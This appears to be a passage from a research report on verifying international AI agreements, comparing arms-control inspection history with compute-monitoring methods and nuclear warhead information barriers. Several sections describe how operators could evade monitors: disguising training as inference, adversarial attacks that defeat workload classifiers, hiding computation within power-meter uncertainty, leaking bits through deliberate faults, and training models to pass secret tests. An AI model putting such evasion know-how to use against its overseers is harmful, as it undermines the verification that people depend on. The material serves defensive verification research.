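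Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted challenge inspections, which let one member demand an inspection of another's sites, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Nobody knows, then, whether a major power would admit inspectors to a secret military site at a rival's demand. The American law that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The acceptance of challenge inspections is therefore weaker evidence that rivals will admit inspectors than the hundreds of inspections carried out under the INF Treaty.

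The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly violated it until defectors exposed its biological weapons programme. In the 1990s the members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, and would have allowed visits and investigations.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving confidence in compliance. These two complaints are connected, because negotiators had already restricted the visits to protect companies and defence laboratories, and each restriction left inspectors less able to verify compliance. Daley also attributes the failure to disputes over export controls. He says the technology is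 hard to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

### Whether less intrusive schemes come first

| Case | Access sought | Access accepted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks, 1958–63 | 20 visits a year, later seven, to the sites of suspicious tremors | None; Moscow had at times offered two or three | The treaty left out underground tests |
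| SALT, 1972 and 1979 | Observation by satellites and other remote sensors | The same, with a promise not to obstruct it | Limits on weapons that satellites could count |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Inspection of declared and suspect sites, and monitoring of factories | 20 visits a year, falling to ten, and up to 30 resident inspectors outside one plant on each side | 2,692 missiles destroyed; inspections ended in 2001 |
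| New START, 2010 | Data exchange and regular inspections | 18 visits a year and no resident inspectors | Russia barred inspections in 2022; the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Short-notice inspection of any suspect site | Challenge inspections with managed access | No member requested one in the first 25 years |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Declarations, visits and investigations | None; the United States rejected the draft | The convention still has no inspections |

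Designers of AI verification often assume that governments will accept less intrusive schemes earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union followed this pattern up to 1987. They agreed to a treaty without inspections in 1963, to monitoring by satellite in 1972 and to on-site inspectors in 1987. But the treaties' limits also became more demanding. In 1963 and 1972, negotiators made inspections unnecessary by limiting only what each side could observe from outside. This history therefore doesn't show whether the early treaties succeeded because they exposed little or because they required little of either side.

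The INF Treaty is harder to reconcile with the assumption. In 1963 the Soviet Union would not let a few inspectors visit the site of a possible earthquake, but 25 years later it allowed foreigners to live beside one of its most important missile plants. It agreed partly because it had less to hide. The State Department's history dates rough nuclear parity to the mid-1970s, so inspectors could no longer reveal the weakness that had worried Khrushchev, and satellites had found the missile bases long before.

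Parity and satellites cannot explain the timing, because both were already in place when the talks collapsed in 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out as new American missiles were arriving in Europe, so the collapse provides little evidence about inspections either way. The Soviet leadership changed between the collapse and the agreement. The treaty also became easier to verify in July 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to ban the missiles worldwide, because any missile found after the deadline would then prove a violation. But he had accepted intrusive inspections in principle nine months earlier, when both sides still expected to keep some of the missiles. The new leadership is the most likely reason the Soviet position shifted, although it might have achieved much less in the conditions of 1963.

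Smaller steps came before the INF Treaty, which could support the case for a gradual approach. In the summer of 1986, American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. That September, at a Stockholm conference, Moscow agreed to let other states inspect its military exercises. Both steps came after Gorbachev took power and only months before he accepted missile inspections. They may have made the larger step easier, but we would also expect them from a leader who had already decided to open up.

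The later cases do not follow the expected order either. New START came nearly two decades after START I but was less intrusive. Governments accepted challenge inspections for chemical weapons, while the United States rejected a biological weapons protocol with weaker visits. That decision came six months after a change of administration, so new leaders can restrict inspectors' access as well as expand it.

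This suggests that a modest rule, such as declaring large training runs, is a sensible candidate for a first AI agreement, but not that more intrusive schemes must wait for years of smaller ones. The United States had its outline ready in February 1986, eight months before Gorbachev agreed to inspections in principle. If it had designed only what previous Soviet leaders would accept, it would have had little to propose.

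### What made access bearable

Reciprocity was one of several features of these treaties that made inspections easier to accept. The United States had no plant that assembled a missile resembling a banned one, so the INF Treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production site at Magna, Utah. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors began at Magna. The two sides had equal rights, but the Soviet Union was more exposed, because Votkinsk was still producing some of its most modern missiles, while Magna had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II the year before.

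The test-ban inspections proposed in 1963 would also have been reciprocal, but this did not help, because Moscow could already learn a great deal about the United States from newspapers and had little to gain from visiting sites there. Reciprocity may matter most when a state believes it has lost it, as Russia claimed it had in 2022, when its inspectors could not travel. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same imbalance if one country had far more large data centres than the other, or published more about them.

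Reciprocal inspections can also require other states to agree. Many of the American missiles were in western Europe, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how inspections there needed the host countries' consent. American companies likewise run data centres abroad.

A quota limits exposure, so a government that admits 20 inspections a year can estimate the most its rival will see and prepare for it. The INF quota also fell over time, as both sides became more confident that the missiles were gone. But a quota gives politicians a single number to fight over. In 1963 the dispute over that number drew attention away from what inspectors could do on arrival, which both sides still had to settle. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a pooled quota, which was more flexible than an annual one. It averaged more visits a year than Moscow had offered and fewer than Washington had asked for, but a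 verifier could have used many of them in one suspicious year. A pooled quota would also suit AI inspections, since a verifier may need few visits in a quiet year and many after an unexplained purchase of chips.

Host control over what inspectors see is the feature with the most consistent record. At Votkinsk, inspectors stayed outside the fence and used equipment that the host had approved. The INF Treaty also let each side ask, up to six times a year, for a better satellite view of a base for longer-range mobile missiles. The host had to open the shelter roofs within six hours and display the missiles, but nobody entered the base. These arrangements worked because inspectors had a narrow question to answer about large objects of known length, and they could answer it from outside. Managed access gives the host similar control at places that inspectors do have to enter, but it has never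 faced a contested challenge inspection.

Host control also makes cheating easier, because a state that can cover equipment or choose the inspectors' instruments can use those powers to hide a violation as well as to protect legitimate secrets. To limit this risk at Votkinsk, the treaty let the Americans choose which canisters to open. The AI scheme described earlier similarly lets the verifier pick hashes at random while the prover keeps the data.

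### How far the cases can be trusted

Six cases are too few to show how much intrusiveness matters compared with trust, military balance or the value of the deal. Four of them involve the same two governments, and the later treaties copied features from the earlier ones, so the cases are not independent. They also leave out any agreement that officials abandoned in private because inspections would have revealed too much, since governments tend to avoid negotiations they expect to fail. Including nuclear safeguards would add many more states, but most of those have given up nuclear weapons.

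The reasons states gave may also be pretexts. A state that doesn't want a treaty can complain of espionage, and one that wants to spy can call its demand verification. Most of the documents on the 1963 talks are American, including the account of what Khrushchev said to Harriman. The evidence about Khrushchev's motives is still unusually good, because the American ambassador's private judgement in 1962 matches what Khrushchev later wrote about himself. The only evidence here about the motives for Russia's decision in 2022 is Putin's public explanation.

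The comparison with AI is weakest on inspectors' access to working facilities, the issue that matters most to a data-centre operator. None of the bilateral treaties put a rival's inspectors inside a working missile factory. The INF Treaty excluded missile production plants from its short-notice inspections, and American inspectors at the Votkinsk plant saw only what came out of the gate. A trained model can leave a data centre through a cable or on a small drive, so a verifier cannot learn much by watching the gate.

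## How much access AI verification needs, step by step

American inspectors at Votkinsk could check compliance by measuring a rail car. A training run can't be measured that way, so a verifier has to infer it from buildings, electricity use, network traffic and what people know. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. National technical means need little or no cooperation. Other methods work only if the suspected state grants access, or if there are rules about advanced chips.

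### Satellites and public records

Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A verifier can compare the images with planning permits, electricity contracts and company accounts to find large data centres and estimate their size. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.4 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips then draws 140 megawatts and needs a power supply that is hard to hide. A site with 5,000 chips draws 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use.

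In the running example, the United States might spot a large Chinese site that was missing from China's declarations, but it could not tell what a declared site was computing. This kind of observation reveals only what was already visible, but it exposes some countries more than others, because a country that publishes more permits and company accounts reveals more. There is little evidence about how often these methods would find a data centre that a government had disguised.

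### Electricity as a measure of computing

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so the electricity a site draws should put an upper limit on the computing it could have done. The verifier could own the meter and add it to an existing site, without relying on the operator's chips or software. But the energy per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, and a meter measures only the total energy used.

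Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this variation would conceal, using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. The verifier knows what work the operator declared but not exactly how much energy it took, so it must accept any reading that honest work could have produced. If the declared work actually took less, the operator can spend the difference on hidden work. As a share of what the chip could do in the whole period, the hidden work is at most:

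(u × spread + idle) ÷ cost

Here u is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The spread is the gap between the most and least energy a declared operation might need. The idle term is the uncertainty about what the chip uses when it is not computing, divided by its capacity. The cost is the least energy a hidden operation needs. On the A100, the spread was 1.09 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the idle term 0.132 and the cost 0.51. If the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the result is 1.16.

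The result can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise number format, in which the chip runs twice as fast. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, which is 58 per cent of the period. At double speed, that gives the same 1.16. The worst case is 42 per cent declared work, because more would leave less time for hidden work and less would give it less cover.

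This is an upper limit, because an operator may not be able to create all the favourable conditions at once. Kimpson and colleagues built a schedule that hid at least 0.41. If the same ratios held at a site with 100,000 chips, a power meter alone could miss the work of at least 41,000 chips, and perhaps as many as 116,000. A meter alone would then be almost useless for enforcing a rule about large training runs.

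More access makes the same meter far more useful. With further permissions, such as repeating the declared work while observing the chip's operating conditions, the limit falls as low as 0.059, or the work of 5,900 chips at the same site. Baker and colleagues still consider that much work worth overseeing if it continues for months. The figure is also valid only if the meter is perfect and the declared work really took place, which a meter cannot establish.

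### Telling training from other work

Verifiers can find out what kind of work a chip is doing more easily than how much. When a developer trains a model, the chip passes data forward through it, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, and the update shows up as a brief dip in the chip's power use.

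Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and used them to build a classifier, software that sorts workloads into training, inference and other work. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on language models that were new to it.

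They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned only from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a test for the weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but that test targets a known disguise, so the higher rate is little evidence of how well the method would catch disguises that nobody has tried yet. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheating state would need more chips or more time.

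A verifier could avoid installing probes by using telemetry, the readings that chips already report. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, and 421 of the 867 training runs were disguised. Their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. Collecting the readings does not noticeably slow the chip, whereas WAVE, a system that reads more detailed counters, adds at least 1,200 per cent to the running time.

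Rahman and Tajdari played both attacker and defender over five rounds. The classifier caught new disguises 95.2 per cent of the time on average, excluding those by an attacker who had studied its inner workings. Such an attacker evaded the version it had studied up to 94 per cent of the time. After being retrained on some of these attacks, the classifier caught others of the same kind between 43 and 87 per cent of the time. Disguised training was easier to detect when it was spread over several chips, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 per cent. That is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the experiment tested groups of eight at most.

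Telemetry also depends on honest readings. A cloud company can use it to check customers because they control only their own software, but an operator colluding with its government could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chip protects the readings from tampering and signs them, and that the verifier can confirm which monitoring software is running. Kimpson and colleagues say that the necessary protections do not yet exist. A probe outside the chip avoids this problem, but someone has to enter the building to install it and then make sure nobody interferes with it.

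Classifiers of this kind learn from examples of forbidden work, so they may fail against an unfamiliar disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried recording only permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. He recorded 23.4 hours on one H200 GPU. On the test day, 188 episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, interrupted the declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The AI model was very small, with 168 million weights, and the simulated operator did not adapt its disguises to evade the monitor.

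This method needs more cooperation, because the verifier must first record the permitted work on the operator's own hardware. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recordings, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while that work ran, so the mistake was obvious. When he mixed a little training into the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training. A verifier can test for such failures by running training openly and checking that the monitor flags it, but this test missed one form of contamination. The verifier would therefore need especially close access while making the recordings.

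False alarms would also add up at a large site. If 100,000 chips were all processing customer requests, an error rate of 3.06 per cent would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them at any moment. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour, although that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. The verifier could look for alarms that persist or appear on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause. None of these experiments tested this approach on a whole data centre.

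Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, training data or code. But the readings would still show when each chip was busy. After a few months, a verifier would know how often a laboratory trained models and how many chips each training run used, which is the kind of inference Daley warned about. Faster measurements may reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's structure and weights.

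The parties could partly limit what the probe reveals by agreeing on a much slower one. Reducing the sampling rate by a factor of 256 barely affected the classifier, although the experiment did not test how much less a slower probe would reveal. The equipment could also keep its recordings on site and send out only an alarm, as Cankaya proposes for the sensors that would detect stray radio and sound signals.

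### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Electrical measurements can show that a chip is probably training a model, but not which model or for what purpose. Checking the data would answer those questions, but would expose the operator's secrets if the verifier saw it. Cankaya's design tries to avoid that exposure by fixing a record of everything and examining only a small part of it, under seal.

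Suppose the United States is checking a Chinese data centre whose operator says it only answers customers' requests. A customer asks a chatbot there to translate a letter.

1. The request arrives through a cable with a network tap on it, and the translation leaves the same way. Both are mixed with other customers' requests, files and administrators' commands.
2. The tap computes a hash of each small group of data packets, without identifying where the letter begins or ends. It attaches no times, because someone could hide information in the last digits of a timestamp. Each government notes when the hashes arrive.
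3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits, so that both governments receive the same signal. The operator computes the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator keeps the traffic, along with a manifest, which is its own list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Weeks later, the American verifier picks some hashes at random, and one of them happens to cover the translation. It sends its choice over a one-way link to the evaluation environment inside the data centre.
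6. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the entry in the manifest and whatever is needed to repeat the computation, including the model.
7. Two computers, one relied on by each government, separately check the traffic against the hash, reassemble the letter and run the model again. If the translation comes out the same, they check that the work was permitted: in this case, that it was inference and not training.
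8. The computers compare their verdicts. If these agree, a short result goes to both governments. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

The letter, its translation and the model never leave the building, and the operator keeps the underlying data. A verifier that collects telemetry, by contrast, can analyse it again whenever better software appears. Under Cankaya's design, the verifier can also run new software on old traffic, but only inside the evaluation environment and only to get a result in the agreed form. The verifier may still be able to estimate how much traffic the site handles from the number of hashes.

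The check can fail in three ways. If the operator cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails outright. If the model gives a different translation, the operator may have lied about the work, or the cause may be a technical fault. If the two computers disagree, no result leaves and the disagreement needs investigating. Cankaya does not specify what an investigation would involve, but notes that a stray memory error can look the same as cheating. A treaty would have to settle the procedure for investigating failures in advance, because a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

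The verifier's computer might also leak information by failing on purpose, since whether a check succeeds or fails can carry one bit to the outside. Cankaya therefore wants a limit on faults. If the limit were ten faults in 3,200 checks, a malicious computer could still send about 95 bits by choosing which checks to spoil. That is far too little to steal a model, but it is most of a 128-bit encryption key, so the operator would have to keep such keys out of the evaluation environment.

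Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the result slightly. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that controls the order of addition and has produced identical results on several types of Nvidia chip.

Training is harder to check this way than inference. *If you can't trust then verify*, an explanatory essay on the design, points out that an inference task such as a translation has a clear beginning and end, while a training run may continue for a long time between saved versions of the model. The operator might have to hand over the whole data centre to repeat one stretch of training. The chips in a training run also exchange far more data with one another than with the outside, and tapping those internal connections costs more.

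For a rule about declaring large training runs, the procedure is therefore most useful indirectly. If random checks confirm that the site's declared inference was real, the verifier can estimate how much of the chips' capacity was left for other work. A training job that sent little data past the taps could still escape the random checks, so the verifier would also need evidence of how busy the chips were. Cankaya includes this kind of accounting as a supporting measure.

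All of this is a design on paper. Cankaya asks specialists to find its mistakes, and Cankaya and colleagues offer only a schematic design for the related tap. The essay describes most of the remaining work as combining existing technologies, but that does not show the combination would survive an attack by a rival intelligence service.

### Limiting what an answer reveals

An evaluation environment protects secrets only if its answers can carry little information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a paragraph of free text can hide many messages in its wording. Designers therefore prefer fixed formats. Equipment can also pad each answer to the same length and release it at a set time, so that its length and timing reveal nothing.

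Narrow answers that look harmless on their own can together reveal a secret. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility among a million, so a verifier that could keep asking whether a training run was above some size would soon know the size almost exactly. Limiting the number of questions and fixing them in advance both help. Under random sampling, the verifier asks the same question about different records, which makes it harder to work out any one secret.

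Some of this already works between organisations that are not enemies. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Participants could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations, and none had to show its data to the others. Such demonstrations use technologies like confidential computing, which relies on the trusted execution environments in recent chips. Harack thinks this kind of technology is probably good enough for checking commercial models but not for protecting state secrets, because it was not designed to withstand attacks by the United States or China.

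The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator that knows the questions can train the model to pass. MIRI adds that an operator might submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses, and suggests running the test in a trusted execution environment that can confirm the two are the same. These problems matter for a rule that requires safety tests, but they hardly arise if governments only have to declare the size of their training runs, since the method of counting need not be secret.

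Engineers can measure how much information a sealed system leaks. Daley's cautious optimism about filtering rests partly on a study that measured leakage in six limited verification tasks. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) shows one way to measure leakage from AI models that process private text. It uses two scores, each running from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (complete leakage). The first covers sensitive passages that appear word for word in the output. For the second, a separate AI model reads the question, the output and the sensitive passages, and judges whether the output reveals any of them through paraphrase, summary, translation or partial statement. Some of the tests use ordinary questions to measure what leaks when nobody is attacking the system.

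A low score on such a test would be reassuring but incomplete evidence, because the judge examines one output at a time and may miss a clue that a specialist would recognize. The test also does not cover the harder case that Daley wants tested, in which attackers combine many answers with other sources.

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for a sealed room. In such a proof, the prover shows mathematically that it has secret data for which some statement is true, without revealing the data. For example, a Chinese operator could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret, and no American device would handle the weights. Cankaya treats this as a fallback for when the technique matures.

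The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights. Without the proof, the chip could run that pass in about a second. At that speed, a site could prove a sample of its work but not all of it. The 3,200 checks in the earlier example would occupy about 30 chips for a day. If computing time rose in proportion to the model's size, a model a hundred times larger would need about 3,000 chips for that day. Results on smaller models suggest that it would rise more slowly, but nobody can rely on that until someone tests it at the larger size.

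A valid proof also establishes only the statement it covers. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass zero-knowledge proofs of inference with little computation, so a proof may not show that the operator did all the work it claimed. Deciding whether a model is dangerous also usually requires outside judgement, which counting operations does not. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses cases in which checking an AI system's output requires a physician's opinion or a laboratory measurement, and examines whether a verifier can check such a claim quickly while the data stay confidential.

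### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

People are the most intrusive means of verification because nobody can control everything they notice. Harack observes that both sides can inspect a program line by line and design it to keep only what the task requires, but they can't guarantee the same of a human inspector. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips will also see and remember how the operator has connected and cooled them.

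Most of the other methods still depend on inspectors, because a tap is of little use if a second cable bypasses it, as is a power meter if the chips have another supply. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, so that a rival would have to recruit several people. Managed access could keep inspectors away from screens and documents, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

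Interviews can reveal things that meters don't record, such as why the operator bought a group of chips or who asked for a training run. They also put different secrets at risk, because an experienced engineer could carelessly reveal a method that would save a rival months of work. The host could limit this risk by agreeing on the questions beforehand and having an official in the room, but an employee who knew of a violation would then be much less likely to mention it than in a private interview.

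A whistleblower programme needs no visits. It might offer employees a secure way to report, protection, a reward and a new home abroad. If each person who knows about a violation has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year is 18 per cent with 10 people, 64 per cent with 50 and 98 per cent with 200.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and there is no good way to measure the real one in advance. A government planning to cheat would try to involve few people and choose loyal ones, and fear could silence all of them at once. But a large secret training run needs researchers, engineers and people to build and supply the site, so it is hard to keep the group very small. Software that does more of the research and engineering would make a small group easier to manage with.

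One credible insider can also expose a violation, but a hundred employees who say they know of none cannot prove that there was none. Harack and colleagues list this unequal burden of proof among the main difficulties of AI verification. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had been running for years. Nobody has tested interviews or whistleblower programmes on a secret AI project the way engineers have tested current probes.

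### Whether less access means less assurance

The methods look different depending on whether intrusiveness means access to the site or the information that reaches the verifier.

| Method | Access to the site | What reaches the verifier | Evidence for its use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and public records | None | Images and published facts | Can locate large sites; little known about disguised ones |
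| Chip telemetry | Little, if secure chips exist | Nine continuous readings for each chip | Experiments with up to eight chips at a time |
| Power meter or current probe | Installation and guarding | An electrical signal, or only an alarm | Experiments on single chips |
| Committed records | Taps, guards, cameras and inspections | Hashes and short verdicts | A design on paper |
| Inspectors and interviews | Entry to buildings and contact with staff | Whatever people see, hear and remember | Long use in arms control; no test on a secret AI project |

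For a given instrument, more access brings more assurance. The power meter is the clearest case, because further permissions cut the hidden work it could miss from 1.16 times a chip's capacity to 0.059 times. Kimpson's current monitor also needed the operator's declaration and a recording session on its hardware before it could work without examples of forbidden training.

Assurance depends less closely on exposure when comparing different instruments. A current probe gives the verifier one signal, compared with nine from telemetry, but its readings are much harder to forge. If committed records worked as intended, they would reveal less about the operator's business than months of telemetry, yet allow the verifier to establish exactly what a sampled piece of work was. A government could then reassure its rival without revealing its secrets.

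The inspected state would still have to let the equipment in. The probe needs someone to install and guard it, and the records need taps, cameras and repeated inspections. These methods reduce what the verifier learns but increase its physical presence. That may suit a government that mainly fears losing a model or a trade secret, but it is a poor fit for one that fears what any foreign visitor might see. Khrushchev had that fear by July 1963, when he withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections a year.

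The evidence is also weakest for the methods with the largest claimed benefits. Engineers have shown on real chips that electrical signals can reveal training and that a determined operator can sometimes conceal it. Nobody has shown that a complete system of taps, stored traffic and sealed evaluation can run at a working data centre, handle false alarms and protect the data centre's secrets from a hostile state. Until someone builds and attacks a prototype, a government that wants strong assurance soon would have to rely more on inspectors and accept that they will see more than the agreement requires.

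## Why trusted equipment was hard to agree on for nuclear warheads

The sealed evaluation environment that Cankaya proposes for AI resembles an older device from nuclear arms control, the information barrier. An information barrier measures a secret object, either a nuclear warhead or part of one, and shows the inspector only a pass or fail result. Engineers have been building these devices since the late 1980s, but no treaty has ever relied on one.

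Past treaties concentrated on missiles, bombers and launchers. According to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, this was because negotiators assumed that these were a good guide to how hard a state could strike, and because nobody had a reliable way to check a warhead without exposing its design. New START counted only long-range warheads in active deployment, so it left out stored, short-range and retired warheads.

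A treaty requiring states to dismantle warheads would need a way to tell real warheads from fakes, because a government could otherwise hand over fakes and hide the real weapons. But a measurement that can identify a warhead may also reveal how much plutonium or uranium it contains and how the designers arranged it. A rival could use this information to plan countermeasures, and a state without nuclear weapons could use it to build its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others to get nuclear weapons, so they could not simply show such data to international inspectors.

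### Who handles the instrument last

Researchers who work on warhead verification call the prover the host and the verifier the inspector. The host fears that the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that it will pass a fake warhead. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who has worked on several of these devices, says that if the host owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

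Glaser also describes a visit by Russian inspectors to the United States in the early 2000s. Their hosts showed them a green light as confirmation that weapon components were real. One inspector said it proved only that the Americans had connected a green light to a battery. This is Glaser's account, not an official record, and it comes from an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

In certification, the host checks that the instrument is safe to use near a weapon and does not store or transmit secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that it works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. The two checks can conflict. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, point out that certification may give the host a chance to alter the instrument, perhaps with no inspector present. The inspector would therefore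 like to examine it again after the measurement, but by then it may contain secret data that the host cannot release.

Under New START, the United States and Russia managed this problem for a much simpler instrument, the neutron detector. Inspectors could use it mainly to confirm that certain objects on missiles or bombers were not nuclear. If the inspecting side supplied the detectors, it had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle them during an eight-hour examination while an inspector watched, and it stored them between visits. Russian specialists spent 30 days examining one new American set before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News.

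Inspectors mostly checked the detector themselves by holding a radioactive source near it and seeing whether the count rose. This left a good deal of room for tampering, but the detector had a narrow purpose and revealed little. An instrument to recognise warheads would be far more complicated and collect far more sensitive data.

### From the detector to the light

Most information barriers work in four steps.

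1. A detector picks up gamma rays from the object. Each isotope, or variety of an element, emits rays of characteristic energies. When a ray strikes the detector, it produces an electrical pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy.
2. A processor measures the pulses and counts how many fall into each range of energies. The resulting spectrum depends on the object's materials, mass and shape, so it is secret.
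3. The processor compares the spectrum with a reference.
4. A green light shows a pass and a red light a fail.

The reference can be a list of attributes that the parties have agreed on and need not keep secret, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. An attribute test is fairly easy to negotiate, but it cannot distinguish a warhead from any other object with enough of the right plutonium.

Alternatively, the processor can compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. This is a stricter test, but the inspector first has to be sure the reference warhead is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that the inspector could make an unannounced visit to a random launch site and pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. The template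 is also secret. Glaser and his colleagues reduced the spectrum of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball to 12 numbers, but even those would have been highly sensitive if the ball had been a warhead.

Both sides have to trust everything between the detector and the light. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) observes that the barrier therefore moves the problem from the warhead to the electronics. A modern chip contains millions of parts, many too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can easily prove that the chip has no hidden functions.

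### The Trilateral Initiative

Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to design a barrier that all three could use. Both countries had more weapons material than they needed, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that the excess never returned to weapons, even while its shape was still secret.

The participants in the Trilateral Initiative chose to accept secret items without trying to prove that these came from warheads, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project from beginning to end. They made this choice because identifying warheads would have exposed more secret information and required templates that the IAEA could authenticate. They could instead have admitted only unclassified material, which would have needed no new system, tried to confirm that each item was a warhead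 of a particular model, or followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles.

The instrument then had to determine only whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed minimum (Mayhew, 2021, *Verification Is Possible*). Weapons-grade meant at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The prototype, known as AVNG, was a large box in which the host placed the item out of the inspectors' sight. It had a green and a red light, and it shut down if anyone opened it.

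The participants had more trouble deciding who should supply the box. If the IAEA did, the American and Russian governments would examine it by methods they would not disclose. They might keep it, or reject it without giving a reason. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not altered it. The three parties eventually agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the initiative ended before they could show this worked.

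American and Russian laboratories kept working on the AVNG and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Tests up to 2010 satisfied Russian security officials, so a host had accepted a barrier designed with its rival. But the IAEA, which would have been the inspector, still had to authenticate the device before using it.

### Britain and Norway

In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began what Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. For their main exercise the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector. A report by the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) describes a June 2009 inspection at a mock-up dismantlement site in Norway, where the teams first field-tested two jointly designed information barriers.

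The first device detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapons material. A later one measured the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Britain and Norway used a simple processor and published the software and circuit diagrams, so anyone could look for flaws in the design. But no one can tell from published plans whether a particular device matches them. The project also provides little evidence about rivals, because the two countries are allies and neither had much reason to sabotage an exercise with a pretend warhead.

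### Duplicates and random choice

One way to check a device that may have hidden functions is to ask for several copies and take most of them apart. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply n copies. The host destroys all but two while examining them, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at no more than:

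2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

The formula gives the chance that, if two copies are bad, the host happens to spare exactly those two. This is 2.2 per cent with ten copies and 0.5 per cent with 20. If one bad copy were enough to leak a secret, the chance of the host sparing it would be 2 ÷ n, which is still 20 per cent with ten copies.

This method also works only if taking a copy apart would reveal the alteration, which is doubtful for a modern chip. It protects the host but not the inspector, because the host has had a chance to tamper with the remaining copies. Vavrek and colleagues propose a check for the inspector. Before handing over the instrument, the inspector runs it through a secret random series of settings and records the results, then repeats the series when the instrument comes back and looks for differences. In the laboratory, this detected two kinds of tampering. But the host would have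 to let the instrument leave after it had measured a weapon, and Vavrek and colleagues still call authentication an open problem.

### A processor from the 1970s

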